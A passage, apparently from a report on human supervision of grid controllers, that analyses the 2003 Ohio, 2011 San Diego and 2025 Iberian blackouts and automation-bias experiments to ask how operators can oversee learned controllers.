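These operators had some reason to doubt the first call. A neighbour reported a brief trip, but a system that normally raised an alarm for every trip had raised none. If the alarms had been working, the neighbour would probably have been mistaken. The missing alarms also led AEP's staff to doubt good evidence. At 15:20, after FirstEnergy had twice seen nothing, they decided to treat their own correct fault record as a "fluke".

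The first sign that anyone in the control room suspected the computers came at 15:42, when an operator told the support staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." The task force found no indication that this operator told the others then. The staff discussed a full restart, which would have fixed the alarms, but decided against it because it would have left them with even less information while the grid was precarious.

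The two inquiries disagree about how much communication inside the control room mattered. The task force calls the lack of information sharing between operators the most critical factor in the delay. The operator responsible for voltage had been asking power plants for help since 13:13 and had told several of them that voltages were sagging. But this operator sat across the hall from the transmission operators, and the desks kept separate handwritten logs. NERC holds that better communication in the control room would not have prevented the blackout, but it may be too confident. Shortly before and after AEP's first call, FirstEnergy's operators also heard that several remote computer terminals had failed. Anyone who put these reports together would have had good reason to test the alarms half an hour before Harding–Chamberlin tripped.

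### 16:05: the cascade

At 15:39 the smaller 138-kilovolt lines around Akron and Cleveland began to fail under the extra load. At 16:05:57 the overloaded Sammis–Star line tripped, which cut the 345-kilovolt route from eastern Ohio into northern Ohio. Lines and generators across the region then disconnected automatically, faster than anyone could respond. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down.

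The task force concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 22% of the area's total, could have prevented the blackout if done before Sammis–Star tripped. The modelling suggests that a smaller cut would have been enough earlier, since dropping 500 to 1,000 MW before 15:41 would have kept Sammis–Star in service, though perhaps not Star–South Canton, which had a tree under it. The task force was less sure about the last moment to act, and said that by 15:46 it may already have been too late.

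Industry policy gave FirstEnergy's operators the authority to cut demand, and the task force later recommended protecting operators who do so. But the company had no automatic scheme for cutting demand in this situation and could switch off few customers remotely. Its manual plan, designed for energy shortages, relied on sending people out to operate switches. The operators had also had no simulator training for emergencies. Working alarms would have given them most of an hour to act, longer than in faster collapses such as the Iberian blackout of 2025, but it is not certain they would have used it well. NERC refuses to count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and attributes the blackout to decisions by the people and organisations responsible.

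### 2011: a correct warning that nobody opened

On 8 September 2011, a cascading outage began while the relevant software was working. About 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico lost power within 11 minutes, including all of San Diego. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, investigated the outage jointly with NERC (FERC and NERC, 2012).

The Imperial Irrigation District, a grid company in southern California, had two transformers side by side at its Coachella Valley substation. Each had a normal rating of 150 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equivalent to megawatts here) and carried about 125 MVA. Protective equipment would disconnect either one at about 191 MVA. Forty-four minutes before the outage, the company's contingency analysis found that losing one transformer would load the other to about 139% of its normal rating, or 209 MVA, so it would disconnect too.

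The inquiry confirmed that the operator did not see this result. The program changed a colour on a page that operators had to open themselves, and nobody had that page open. It had no audible alarm or pop-up for the result.

Then a technician in Arizona skipped a step while isolating some equipment, and a 500-kilovolt line tripped. Power shifted onto both Coachella Valley transformers at once, and both disconnected within 40 seconds. The program had analysed a different failure, but the same precaution, running more local generation beforehand, would have reduced the load on both transformers.

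The operator probably would not have taken that precaution even after seeing the result. FERC and NERC found no indication that the company would have acted. Its program had given the same kind of warning on several days that summer, and each time the company had relied on a plan to start more generation if the first transformer failed. That plan would have left just enough time on most days, but not on 8 September, because even the fastest generators took about ten minutes to reach full output. The company has since required its operators to keep the results on screen at all times, which solves the problem of noticing them but does not by itself correct the judgement that there would be time to wait.

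Even with a better display, the program could not have accurately predicted the effect of losing the Arizona line, because the company's model covered very little of the network beyond its own borders. Arizona Public Service, which operated that line, had a state estimator and a contingency analysis program, but neither was working. It used a manual of cases that engineers had studied in advance.

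The regional coordinator had a wider view. Its operator noticed that the Coachella Valley transformers had tripped, but was concentrating on when the 500-kilovolt line would return, which Arizona Public Service wrongly expected within minutes. Unlike in Ohio, where the alarms had stopped, so many were sounding that the operator had difficulty deciding which ones to follow.

### What carries over to a learned controller

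None of this software used machine learning. FirstEnergy's alarm program followed rules that programmers had written, and the Imperial Irrigation District's analysis was correct within its scope. The two blackouts therefore do not show how often a learned controller would fail. They are also a poor guide to the failure rate of alarm software, because investigators study the days that end in disaster, and no comparable report covered FirstEnergy's earlier alarm failures.

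The evidence about people applies more readily to learned controllers. Operators took the absence of a signal to mean the grid was healthy, and they discounted outside reports that conflicted with it. There is no obvious reason they would behave differently if the silent component were a neural network.

A learned controller would make the problem worse in one respect. Most of the grid controllers described earlier do nothing until a line approaches its limit, so long periods of inaction are normal. If such a controller acts once a day on average, the same arithmetic shows that after 90 minutes of inaction the operator would put the probability of failure at about one in 1,000. That estimate would take almost nine days of inaction to reach 88%, so operators could not supervise this controller by waiting for it to go quiet.

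Engineers usually guard against silent failure with a heartbeat, a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. FirstEnergy's diagnostics at 15:08 show the risk of relying on one, because they correctly reported that a process was running when it was doing nothing useful. A test alarm that has to reach the operator's desk would have exposed the failure within minutes. The equivalent for a controller would be to periodically give a copy of it readings from an overloaded grid and check that it responds sensibly. This test would catch a stalled program, but not a policy that runs perfectly and has learned to leave the town's power plant off.

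A controller can also fail while still producing output. If its inputs froze, a policy network would keep choosing actions based on the state of the grid when the readings stopped. FirstEnergy's chart pens failed in a similar way, and nobody reported them. The company also lost an automatic control function that afternoon, when the program that adjusted its power plants to match demand went down twice, for about 14 minutes each time. These failures apparently had no effect on the blackout, but the task force could not establish how the staff had identified the loss of the control signal, or whether they discussed it.

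These cases are a good reason to give operators a second view of the grid that does not depend on the controller, but they also show how easily that view can fail to be independent. FirstEnergy's backup server had its own hardware, but the stalled program was carried over to it. MISO had separate staff, software and offices, but its model depended on other companies reporting their outages. A learned controller and the contingency analysis meant to check it could also share a fault if both took their data from one state estimator. If the estimator wrongly showed a line in service, the controller might send power over it, and the contingency analysis would miss the error. The safety shield described earlier would have the same weakness unless it had its own source of data.

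Tools probably can't be fully independent, since they all ultimately rely on measurements from the same grid. A more realistic aim is at least one always-visible display that takes switch positions and flows directly from the substations, bypassing both the controller and the estimator. NERC thought that a wall-mounted map board showing which lines were in service would have let FirstEnergy's operators notice the trips even without alarms. The board would not have shown that the grid was no longer N-1 secure, so the operators would also have needed a working contingency analysis.

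Operators also need a rule for what to do when two sources disagree. FirstEnergy's operators had a neighbour's report and a silent alarm system, and they trusted the alarm system without testing it. A company could require operators to test the silent source whenever they can't explain a disagreement. This would waste some time, because the outside report will often be wrong. At FirstEnergy, it would have meant testing the alarms at 14:32, 33 minutes before the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped.

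## How much can a person do in the time a failure takes?

FirstEnergy's operators would have had most of an hour to act in 2003 if their alarms had been working. On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal went from ordinary readings to a complete blackout in about a minute and a half. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies, coordination centres and regulators to investigate the blackout. The panel's press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first driven by overvoltage. The panel found that several weaknesses in voltage control combined to cause it. Operators could see signs of trouble for half an hour before the collapse but had almost no time to act once it began.

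### Why high voltage can feed on itself

Voltage on a transmission grid depends mainly on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing any work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded lines supply it, which tends to make voltages high. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, and in Spain they connected them by hand.

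Power plants can absorb reactive power too. Spanish rules required large conventional plants to adjust their absorption to the voltage, though several of them fell short that day. Wind and solar plants only had to absorb a fixed proportion of their output. The strongest setting given in the US Electric Power Research Institute's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) is a power factor of 0.98, at which a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) for every megawatt it produces. If 500 MW of solar output disappears, up to 100 Mvar of absorption disappears with it. The lines out of the region also carry less power, which raises the voltage further. If the rise then disconnects another plant, the process repeats.

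### Two oscillations and their cure

Between 12:03 and 12:08, power and voltage across the peninsula rose and fell about 0.63 times a second. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that investigators traced this oscillation to unstable power converters (the electronics that connect solar plants and similar equipment to the grid) in southern Spain. Between 12:19 and 12:22, distant parts of the European grid swung in opposite directions in a slower oscillation, about once every five seconds.

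Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol for oscillations. They reconnected lines, reduced exports from Spain to France, and switched the direct-current link between the two countries to a constant flow. The oscillations died down. But less power was now spread over more lines, so the voltage rose, though it stayed within the permitted range. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) concludes that these pre-defined actions made the high-voltage problem worse.

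The oscillations also caused periods of low voltage, and operators disconnected shunt reactors to counter them. They began to reconnect the reactors as the voltage recovered. According to ENTSO-E, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators could not connect the rest before the collapse.

EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. In one ten-minute stretch, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage settings of direct-current links. They switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa sponsored EPRI's review, and whether the grid company or the power plants were to blame is disputed. The review's criticism of the control room therefore deserves some caution, but the switching counts come from the panel's earlier factual report.

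### Eighty-one seconds

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise as large wind and solar plants begin cutting output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and 355 MW of generation is lost |
| 12:33:16 | Plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
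| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are out |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |

Some of the plants that cut their output in the first minute were probably responding to market prices. Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected when the voltage got too high, and neither the grid company nor the local network operators could monitor most of them. By 12:33:18 Spain had lost about 2.5 gigawatts of generation.

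The first trip happened while the transmission voltage was normal. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the panel's slides for an engineering workshop, gives 417.9 kilovolts (kV) on the transmission side of the Granada transformer, below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. EPRI thinks the voltage was probably too high on the power plants' side. Transformers can adjust their ratio to correct this, but they typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before the first adjustment, and the transmission voltage was changing faster than that.

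Even where the transmission voltage became extreme, it stayed above 110% of nominal for only 16 seconds, according to a chapter of the panel's report reprinted in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). The European scale for classifying grid incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds.

### The time condition

An operator who wants to stop a failure has to notice it, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. The same is true of an operator who wants to override a controller. The attempt can succeed only if

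$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < T,$$

where $T$ is the time the system takes to reach the limit beyond which the response no longer helps. For an override, the clock starts when the controller takes the bad action, or when it fails to take a necessary one.

The separation from France and Morocco came 24 seconds after the Granada trip. According to the panel's slides, the point of no return came just after the third loss of generation, about 20 seconds after the first, so the useful time was even shorter.

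The busiest stretch that EPRI describes had 24 switching actions in ten minutes, or one every 25 seconds. At that pace, the operators would not have completed a single action in 20 seconds. If they had started at 12:32:00, they could have completed three before the third loss, but they would also have needed some of that time to notice, diagnose and decide. The pace is only a rough guide, since several people may have been switching in parallel, and they might have gone faster in an emergency.

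Detection alone would probably have taken most of the minute. An alarm set at the legal limit would not have sounded at Granada before the transformer tripped, because the voltage there never reached that limit. Diagnosis would also have been hard. Voltages had been swinging since 10:30, at one point by about 45 kV in five minutes, and had always come back. An operator who saw another rise at 12:32:20 had little reason to think this one was different.

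Could the grid company have bought its operators more time by keeping the voltage lower? If the voltage is $V$, the limit is $V_{\max}$ and the voltage rises at a steady rate $r$, then

$$T = \frac{V_{\max} - V}{r}.$$

On 22 April, six days before the blackout, voltages in south-western Spain rose by about 20 kV in under two minutes, or at least 10 kV a minute. On the day of the blackout, some rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds. A voltage starting at 420 kV would reach 435 kV in at most 90 seconds at the first rate and at most 30 seconds at the second. Starting at 410 kV, it would take at most 150 and 50 seconds. The extra 10 kV of margin would have added between 20 seconds and a minute, which is a great help to automatic equipment but only a little help to an operator.

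Reducing $r$ is more promising. If wind and solar plants absorb more reactive power when the voltage rises, they slow the rise even if nobody in the control room notices it. The panel recommends this and a return to the European upper limit of 420 kV. UKERC notes that the Spanish grid company had already identified the gap in the rules for renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

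### Time to act, without a clear reason

The second oscillation ended at 12:22, so the operators had ten minutes before the voltage began its final rise. At the pace above, that was enough for another 24 switching actions. The operators could have had time to act in advance if they had known what to prevent.

The operators had several reasons not to connect every reactor at 12:25. All voltages were within limits. Another oscillation might have lowered the voltage again, forcing them to disconnect the reactors. According to pv magazine, they also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what the generators were supplying.

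The operators' analysis tools may have been little help. Contingency analysis typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, and EPRI points out that rapid switching can outpace it. If it runs every ten minutes, the next run starts an average of five minutes after any given change. At one action every 25 seconds, the operators would make 12 more changes in that time. Public reports do not describe how the Spanish control room's tools performed that day.

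On the other hand, there were signs of a wider voltage problem. The surge on 22 April and the swings on the morning of the blackout had both disconnected some of the grid's customers. In recorded calls that Endesa supplied to EPRI, the transmission operators themselves spoke of a shortage of power plants able to control voltage in the south. The review asks why the company did not start hydroelectric plants, which start quickly and can both control voltage and damp oscillations. The question seems fair, but the review doesn't establish that starting them would have prevented the blackout.

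Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid company, denies that it failed. In its response to the final report, Red Eléctrica (2026) says that every security analysis had shown the system meeting the required criteria, and that power plants then disconnected incorrectly at least nine times. It argues that N-1 security protects against one failure, and that this event was at least "N-9".

The nine disconnections had a common cause, because each one raised the voltage for the plants that remained. The arithmetic is right, but it makes them sound independent. A contingency analysis that removes one plant and holds everything else constant would miss the link between them. To catch it, the analysis would have to include the other plants' protection settings, and the panel found that many of those settings differed from the rules or from what the system needed.

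The simulations partly support both sides. The panel's own work indicates that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Red Eléctrica cites simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout does not happen if the conventional plants absorb more reactive power. Neither result shows whether a competent operator looking at the screens at 12:25 would have seen what the grid needed.

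### Matching supervision to the time left

A grid company therefore has to decide which decisions its operators have time to supervise. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (2026), Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos had senior and regional operators think aloud about their decisions in two sessions in TenneT's control room. The operators' reasoning depended heavily on how certain the forecasts were and how much time was left to act. As real time approaches, forecasts become more certain, but operators have less time to use them.

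From this the researchers derived three patterns for working with decision-support software, each built around an example of a congested grid.

The day before, forecasts may all show lines overloading, but in different places. The operator picks two forecasts that differ, has the software find measures for each, and has it test each set of measures against the other forecast. This produces a set of plans, and the operator can wait to see how the weather develops before committing to one.

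The operator adjusts the plans during the day. If most of the good plans configure a substation the same way, the operator keeps that configuration, asks the software to search again for ways to resolve the remaining overloads, and assembles a set of measures to apply in stages. The software keeps checking these measures against new forecasts and alerts the operator when a plan will no longer work.

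In real-time use, a line has already failed. The operator tells the software which region to look at and how soon the solution must work, which in the example is less than five minutes. The operator then chooses one plan from the results.

These patterns are design proposals, and Koster and colleagues did not test whether they improve operators' decisions. The underlying tool, GridOptions, searches for plans by optimisation rather than reinforcement learning. The basic trade-off would still apply to a learned controller, because it comes from the forecasts and the time available.

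Their "real time" is measured in minutes. The whole Iberian collapse, from the first rise in voltage to the separation from France, took less than a third of that five-minute window. For anything faster, operators have to act earlier, by limiting what automatic equipment or a controller may do. The table adds this as a fourth row and shows which decision of each kind came up in Spain.

| Time left | What a person can supervise | A decision of this kind in April 2025 |
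|---|---|---|
| A day | The choice between plans | Which plants will control voltage in the south |
| Hours | Adjustments to the plan | Whether to start more plants after the swings at 10:30 |
| Minutes | One response, within limits the operator sets | How many reactors to reconnect after 12:22 |
| Seconds | Only the settings, in advance | At what voltage a reactor connects by itself |

The first row describes a real decision. On the evening of 27 April, a generating unit in Andalusia that was due to run all the next day became unavailable. Another unit replaced it overnight. According to the panel's slides, the grid company carried out security assessments in the morning and concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. EPRI found that fewer large plants able to control voltage were running on 28 April than on any other day of 2025. If a learned controller had made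 the same choice, an operator would have had hours to question it.

The drawback of setting limits in advance is that somebody has to foresee when a setting will stop being sensible. For example, holding the flow constant on the direct-current link to France had helped stop the oscillations, but the link was still in that mode during the collapse. It kept exporting power from a country that was rapidly losing generation until three seconds after the alternating-current lines had disconnected.

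### Does speed require a learned controller?

The Iberian blackout supports the case for automatic control in general, not for learned control in particular. Grids with a lot of solar and wind power can fail within seconds and people need minutes to respond, so a machine has to act, but most automatic control involves no learning.

The panel's recommendation concerns ordinary automation. Power Magazine says the panel called for grid companies to control shunt reactors automatically instead of by hand. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports the recommendation more cautiously, saying the companies should analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. ENTSO-E's official summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, describes the recommended solutions as "already technologically deployable".

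Several countries have such equipment. According to EPRI, the French grid company switches about half of its reactors and similar devices automatically. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault caused 35 devices to switch automatically in quick succession. Voltages briefly went too low and too high, but the switching helped prevent a collapse. At the Spanish operators' busiest pace, 35 manual actions would have taken nearly 15 minutes.

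Such a scheme can use a very short rule, such as connecting the reactor if the voltage at this substation stays above a threshold for a few seconds. The threshold matters a great deal. The last readings on the busbars at the Badajoz substations, before plants there disconnected at 12:33:16, were about 430 kV. If the voltage had risen evenly from 420 kV at 12:32:00, it would have passed 425 kV at 12:32:38. A rule with that threshold and a five-second delay would have connected a reactor at 12:32:43, 33 seconds before the plants disconnected. A rule set at Spain's legal limit of 435 kV would not have connected one. The real rise was surely less even, and one reactor might not have been enough, but a simple rule could at least have acted in time.

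Red Eléctrica objects on technical grounds to relying so heavily on reactors. In its analysis of the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2025) maintained that its reactors and capacitors worked correctly but are static devices, unsuited to replacing the dynamic control that power plants were obliged to provide. A reactor is either on or off, while a generator can continuously adjust its absorption of reactive power. During an oscillation, a badly tuned automatic scheme might switch reactors in and out repeatedly and make matters worse. The company says that many of the panel's proposals are already in place or under way in Spain, and that it will study whether the others are feasible.

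This disagreement is about which equipment should respond and by how much. Continuous voltage control at a power plant is also conventional engineering, where a regulator compares the voltage with a target and corrects the difference. So if Red Eléctrica is right about reactors, that does not strengthen the case for a learned controller.

A better objection to simple rules is that some of them acted on 28 April but did not prevent the blackout. Spain and Portugal both had schemes that disconnect customers automatically when frequency falls, and these worked as designed. But their designers had planned for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage, and EPRI suggests that this may have made the overvoltage worse. A fixed rule works only for the kinds of failure its designers had in mind, and this was the first European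 blackout of its kind.

A learned controller might not have done better in that respect. If no overvoltage cascade occurs in training, the controller isn't rewarded for preparing for one, as with the town whose lines never trip in the simulator. The grid controllers described earlier are also poorly suited to stopping such a collapse, because they act in five-minute steps and all of it could have happened between two decisions.

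A learned controller might be more useful in the hours and minutes before a failure. The hard part on 28 April was seeing that reconnected lines, lower exports, disconnected reactors and a shortage of suitable power plants in the south were adding up to a dangerous position. Such conditions can combine in many ways, and no short rule covers them all. A controller trained on realistic voltage behaviour might recognise a dangerous combination earlier than a person would, although nobody has shown this on a live grid. An operator would also have time to question the controller's proposal and reject it.

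If a company wanted a learned controller to switch reactors within seconds, its operators could not supervise each action, but they could decide beforehand how many reactors it may switch per minute and at what voltage a fixed rule takes over. A safety shield could enforce those limits. The operators would need to review the limits whenever the grid changed, including after they carried out a protocol for another problem.

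## Why do operators accept wrong advice from a system that is usually right?

An operator with ten minutes to spare can question a controller's proposal, but a good controller is usually right, so most checks find no error. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how this affects people, mainly in simulators, and they distinguish two related problems.

Complacency is monitoring or checking an automated system too little, while automation bias is using the system's output in place of one's own checking. Automation bias can lead to errors of omission or commission. In the town on two lines, an operator makes an omission error by leaving the power plant off because the controller did not recommend starting it, and a commission error by shutting the plant down because the controller wrongly recommended it.

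Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, traced both complacency and automation bias to attention. People with several tasks at once shift their attention away from the one a machine seems to be handling. This is often sensible, but it leaves them badly placed when the machine is wrong. The review found both problems in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency. Automation bias also affected teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

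A study of pilots shows that professionals can accept wrong advice. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises the study, which Sarter and Schroeder published in 2001. The pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or the tail. One aid showed where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Pilots made more correct decisions with an aid than without one when its information was right, but they did worse than without one when it was wrong, mainly because they followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The loss was larger with the aid that recommended a response.

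### One wrong diagnosis in nineteen

Manzey and colleagues ran their own experiments on a task closer to control-room work. Participants supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which automatically kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set ranges. Occasionally a part failed, such as a valve that leaked or stuck, and an alarm came on. The participant then had to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. Participants also had two side tasks, including recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

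Most readings stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. This gave the researchers a log of what each person had checked before ordering a repair.

The first experiment had 56 engineering students, in four groups of 14. All trained for a day and passed a test on the procedures. One group always worked without help. The other three each had a different aid: one only gave a diagnosis, one also listed the actions to take, and one carried out those actions itself once the participant confirmed. The researchers told these groups that their aid was reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

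Everyone worked by hand for the first 40 minutes. The aids then helped for three 40-minute blocks and got 18 diagnoses in a row right, but the nineteenth was wrong.

| Group | Correct first repair orders while the aids were right | Wrong on the nineteenth fault |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 91% | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis only | About 100% | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | About 100% | 7 of 14 |
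| Diagnosis, then acts after confirmation | About 100% | 5 of 14 |

Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 followed its wrong advice and made an error that only one of the 14 people without an aid made. The type of aid made no significant difference, but with only 14 people in each group, that is weak evidence that it never matters. The pilot study and another experiment that Manzey and colleagues cite, on military command decisions, both found that wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a specific decision.

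The aids still reduced the total number of errors. At a 9% error rate, a person without an aid would get about 1.7 of the 19 faults wrong, while a person with one got about 0.4 wrong. If people kept following wrong advice 43% of the time, they would do better without an aid only if it were wrong more than about one time in five. A company that looks only at average performance would be right to install such an aid.

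The average hides a change in the kind of error. In this simulator, the alarm stayed on after a wrong repair order, so the participant could try again, but a missing N-1 precaution sets off no alarm. The aid also makes two people more likely to be wrong together. Without it, one person in 14 misdiagnosed the nineteenth fault, so the chance that two people working independently would both be wrong is about 0.5%. With the aid, the chance is about 18%, even assuming that seeing the first person agree with the machine doesn't influence the second. A second operator is therefore less protection than it appears.

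### Looking without seeing

Eleven of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The other seven had skipped some of those readings.

The logs show that participants who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that those who missed it had looked at the readings without taking them in.

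They tested this in a second experiment, with 88 engineering students and only the most automated aid. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the participant had to report which readings they had opened and what those had shown. Eleven people accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had not checked everything. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of these said that a nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid, but could not give a clear reason for accepting its diagnosis. Among the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four had similar memory gaps.

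These numbers are small, and people who have just made a mistake may remember badly for other reasons, but the two experiments agree. The result matters for anyone who wants proof of supervision. A grid company could log which screens its operators open before they approve a controller's action. In the first experiment, such a log would have shown a complete check by 11 people who missed the error. Even if all 24 people who caught the error also made a complete check, such checks worked only 69% of the time (24 of 35).

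A better record would include something the operator can supply only by understanding the readings. For the town, the software could have the operator enter the flow that the remaining line would carry if one line tripped, before it shows the controller's recommendation. This would add time to every decision, and none of these experiments tested it.

### What one failure teaches

The second experiment also tested whether people become more careful after an aid has given them wrong advice. Half of the participants received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Everyone then received five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one.

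| Correct diagnoses before the final one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Without an earlier failure, 20% of people followed the wrong advice, compared with 5% after one. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to seven people. Manzey and colleagues note that it matches the result of an earlier experiment in the same line of research.

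This result is compatible with the review's finding that training does not prevent automation bias, because the participants who had not experienced an earlier failure had also been trained, and warned that the aid could be wrong. Experiencing a failure is evidently more effective than a warning. For a grid company, this suggests including wrong advice in simulator exercises, so that operators first encounter a bad recommendation there rather than during a storm.

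It is unclear how long the lesson lasts. Trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and then recovered over roughly 20 correct diagnoses, though never to the level of people who had seen no failure. Checking did not decline correspondingly as trust recovered. People who had seen a failure went on to open 97% of the necessary readings, against 92% for the others. A survey of operators' trust would have missed this. However, the only two errors among people who had seen a failure came after 20 correct diagnoses rather than five, which could be chance or the first sign that the protection fades. The session lasted about two hours, whereas a controller may run for months between errors.

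A longer record of good advice did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice, which surprised the researchers. If anything, it made them less likely to, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The size of the effect also varies widely between experiments. With the same aid, 36% of users followed the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment, and 20% of those who had not experienced an earlier failure did so in the second. In two earlier studies on similar tasks, the figures were 21% and 75%. It is well established that people follow wrong advice, but no single rate exists that a company could apply to its own control room.

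### Taking over again

In the first experiment, everyone went back to working by hand for the last 40 minutes so the researchers could measure return-to-manual performance. All three groups that had used an aid diagnosed faults faster than they had at the start, presumably because of practice. The two groups that had carried out the actions themselves throughout the experiment became considerably better at controlling the oxygen level by hand during a fault, while the group whose aid had acted for them got slightly worse.

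Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak, and think a few hours in a laboratory may understate what happens over years. The pattern is still informative, because all three aids supplied diagnoses and yet nobody's diagnosing suffered. A likely reason is that checking a diagnosis uses the same readings and knowledge as making one, whereas people who only press a confirm button get no practice at stabilising the oxygen. If so, checking diagnoses catches errors and also keeps operators able to make diagnoses themselves.

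The way a person approves an action may also affect how carefully they check it. The most automated aid in this experiment waited for confirmation, so a participant who confirmed quickly also fixed the fault quickly. Its users spent less time checking than users of the diagnosis-only aid and were more likely to skip the most laborious checks. In an earlier experiment by Lorenz and others, the most automated aid acted by itself unless the participant vetoed it within a fixed time. Its users gained nothing by hurrying, and they spent more time checking than people with a less automated aid. They also performed better when the automation later failed completely.

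Manzey and colleagues warn that the groups in that study differed in time pressure and that practice effects were strong, so it is hard to say what caused the result. A veto also has a drawback for the grid, because the action goes ahead if the operator is on the telephone when the time runs out.

### Is light checking a mistake?

Suppose a controller makes 200 decisions a week and one of them is wrong. Checking a decision takes three minutes and has an 80% chance of catching an error if there is one. Checking all 200 takes ten hours a week and catches an average of 0.8 errors. Checking a random tenth takes one hour a week and catches an average of 0.08 errors, so over twelve weeks the operator catches about one error and misses about eleven.

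Light checking sounds negligent when put that way, but it can be a reasonable choice. Each error caught costs 12.5 hours of checking under either plan. More generally, if a decision is wrong with probability $p$, a check finds the error with probability $d$ and takes time $c$, and a caught error saves $L$ (measured in the same units as $c$), a check is worth making when

$$p\,d\,L > c.$$

With the numbers above, $L$ has to exceed 750 minutes of an operator's time. If the controller improves to one error in 2,000 decisions, $L$ has to exceed 125 hours. A person who checks less as the machine gets better may be doing this calculation roughly right, and calling that person complacent assumes we know how much checking would have been ideal. Manzey and colleagues addressed this problem by working out which readings were strictly necessary for each diagnosis, following earlier work by Moray and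 Inagaki. They found that participants mostly cut back on readings that were useful but not necessary.

Errors on a grid vary too much in cost for this defence to be convincing. An unnecessary redispatch may cost less than the checking, while the 2003 blackout cost billions of dollars. The operator should therefore check the dangerous decisions and accept the harmless ones unchecked. If the most dangerous tenth of decisions contained half of the errors, checking that tenth would catch one error every two and a half weeks, for the same hour of work.

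Participants in the first experiment instead checked less where checking took the most effort. They opened 98% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex ones, which also required them to intervene in the system to confirm the diagnosis. On the grid, the decisions that take the most effort to check may also be the ones that most need checking, because a combination of several switching actions is both harder to verify and easier to get wrong.

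The calculation also treats $d$ as fixed. In the first experiment, 57% of the people with an aid caught an error that occurred once in 19 diagnoses. An operator who sees one error in 200 decisions may well be less likely to catch it, and the looking-without-seeing results suggest that checking more decisions would not necessarily help.

The operator doesn't know $p$ either, and learns it only slowly from light checking. Suppose the controller starts making three errors a week after the grid changes, as could happen with a change like Swissgrid's new pricing rule. An operator who checks a random tenth of the controller's advice would still have about a 38% chance of catching no errors in four weeks, compared with 73% at the old error rate. A month without a caught error is therefore poor evidence that the controller is still as good as it was.

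Whether ten hours a week is too much depends on the control room. At a desk staffed around the clock, checking all 200 decisions would take 6% of the 168 hours in a week, although many of the decisions would probably fall in the busiest hours. But the 200 decisions don't include the times when the controller decides to do nothing. A controller that works in five-minute steps makes 2,016 decisions a week, and checking each for three minutes would take 60% of the time at one desk. Nobody would do this by hand, but an automatic contingency analysis can cover the steps where the controller does nothing, provided it doesn't share the controller's mistakes.

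### Trials in a simulated chemical plant

The life-support aids involved no machine learning. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested advice that came partly from RL. Their 47 participants were graduate students in chemical engineering, who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. One group had procedures on a screen. The other had the same procedures and a panel of AI suggestions. (The reported group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48.)

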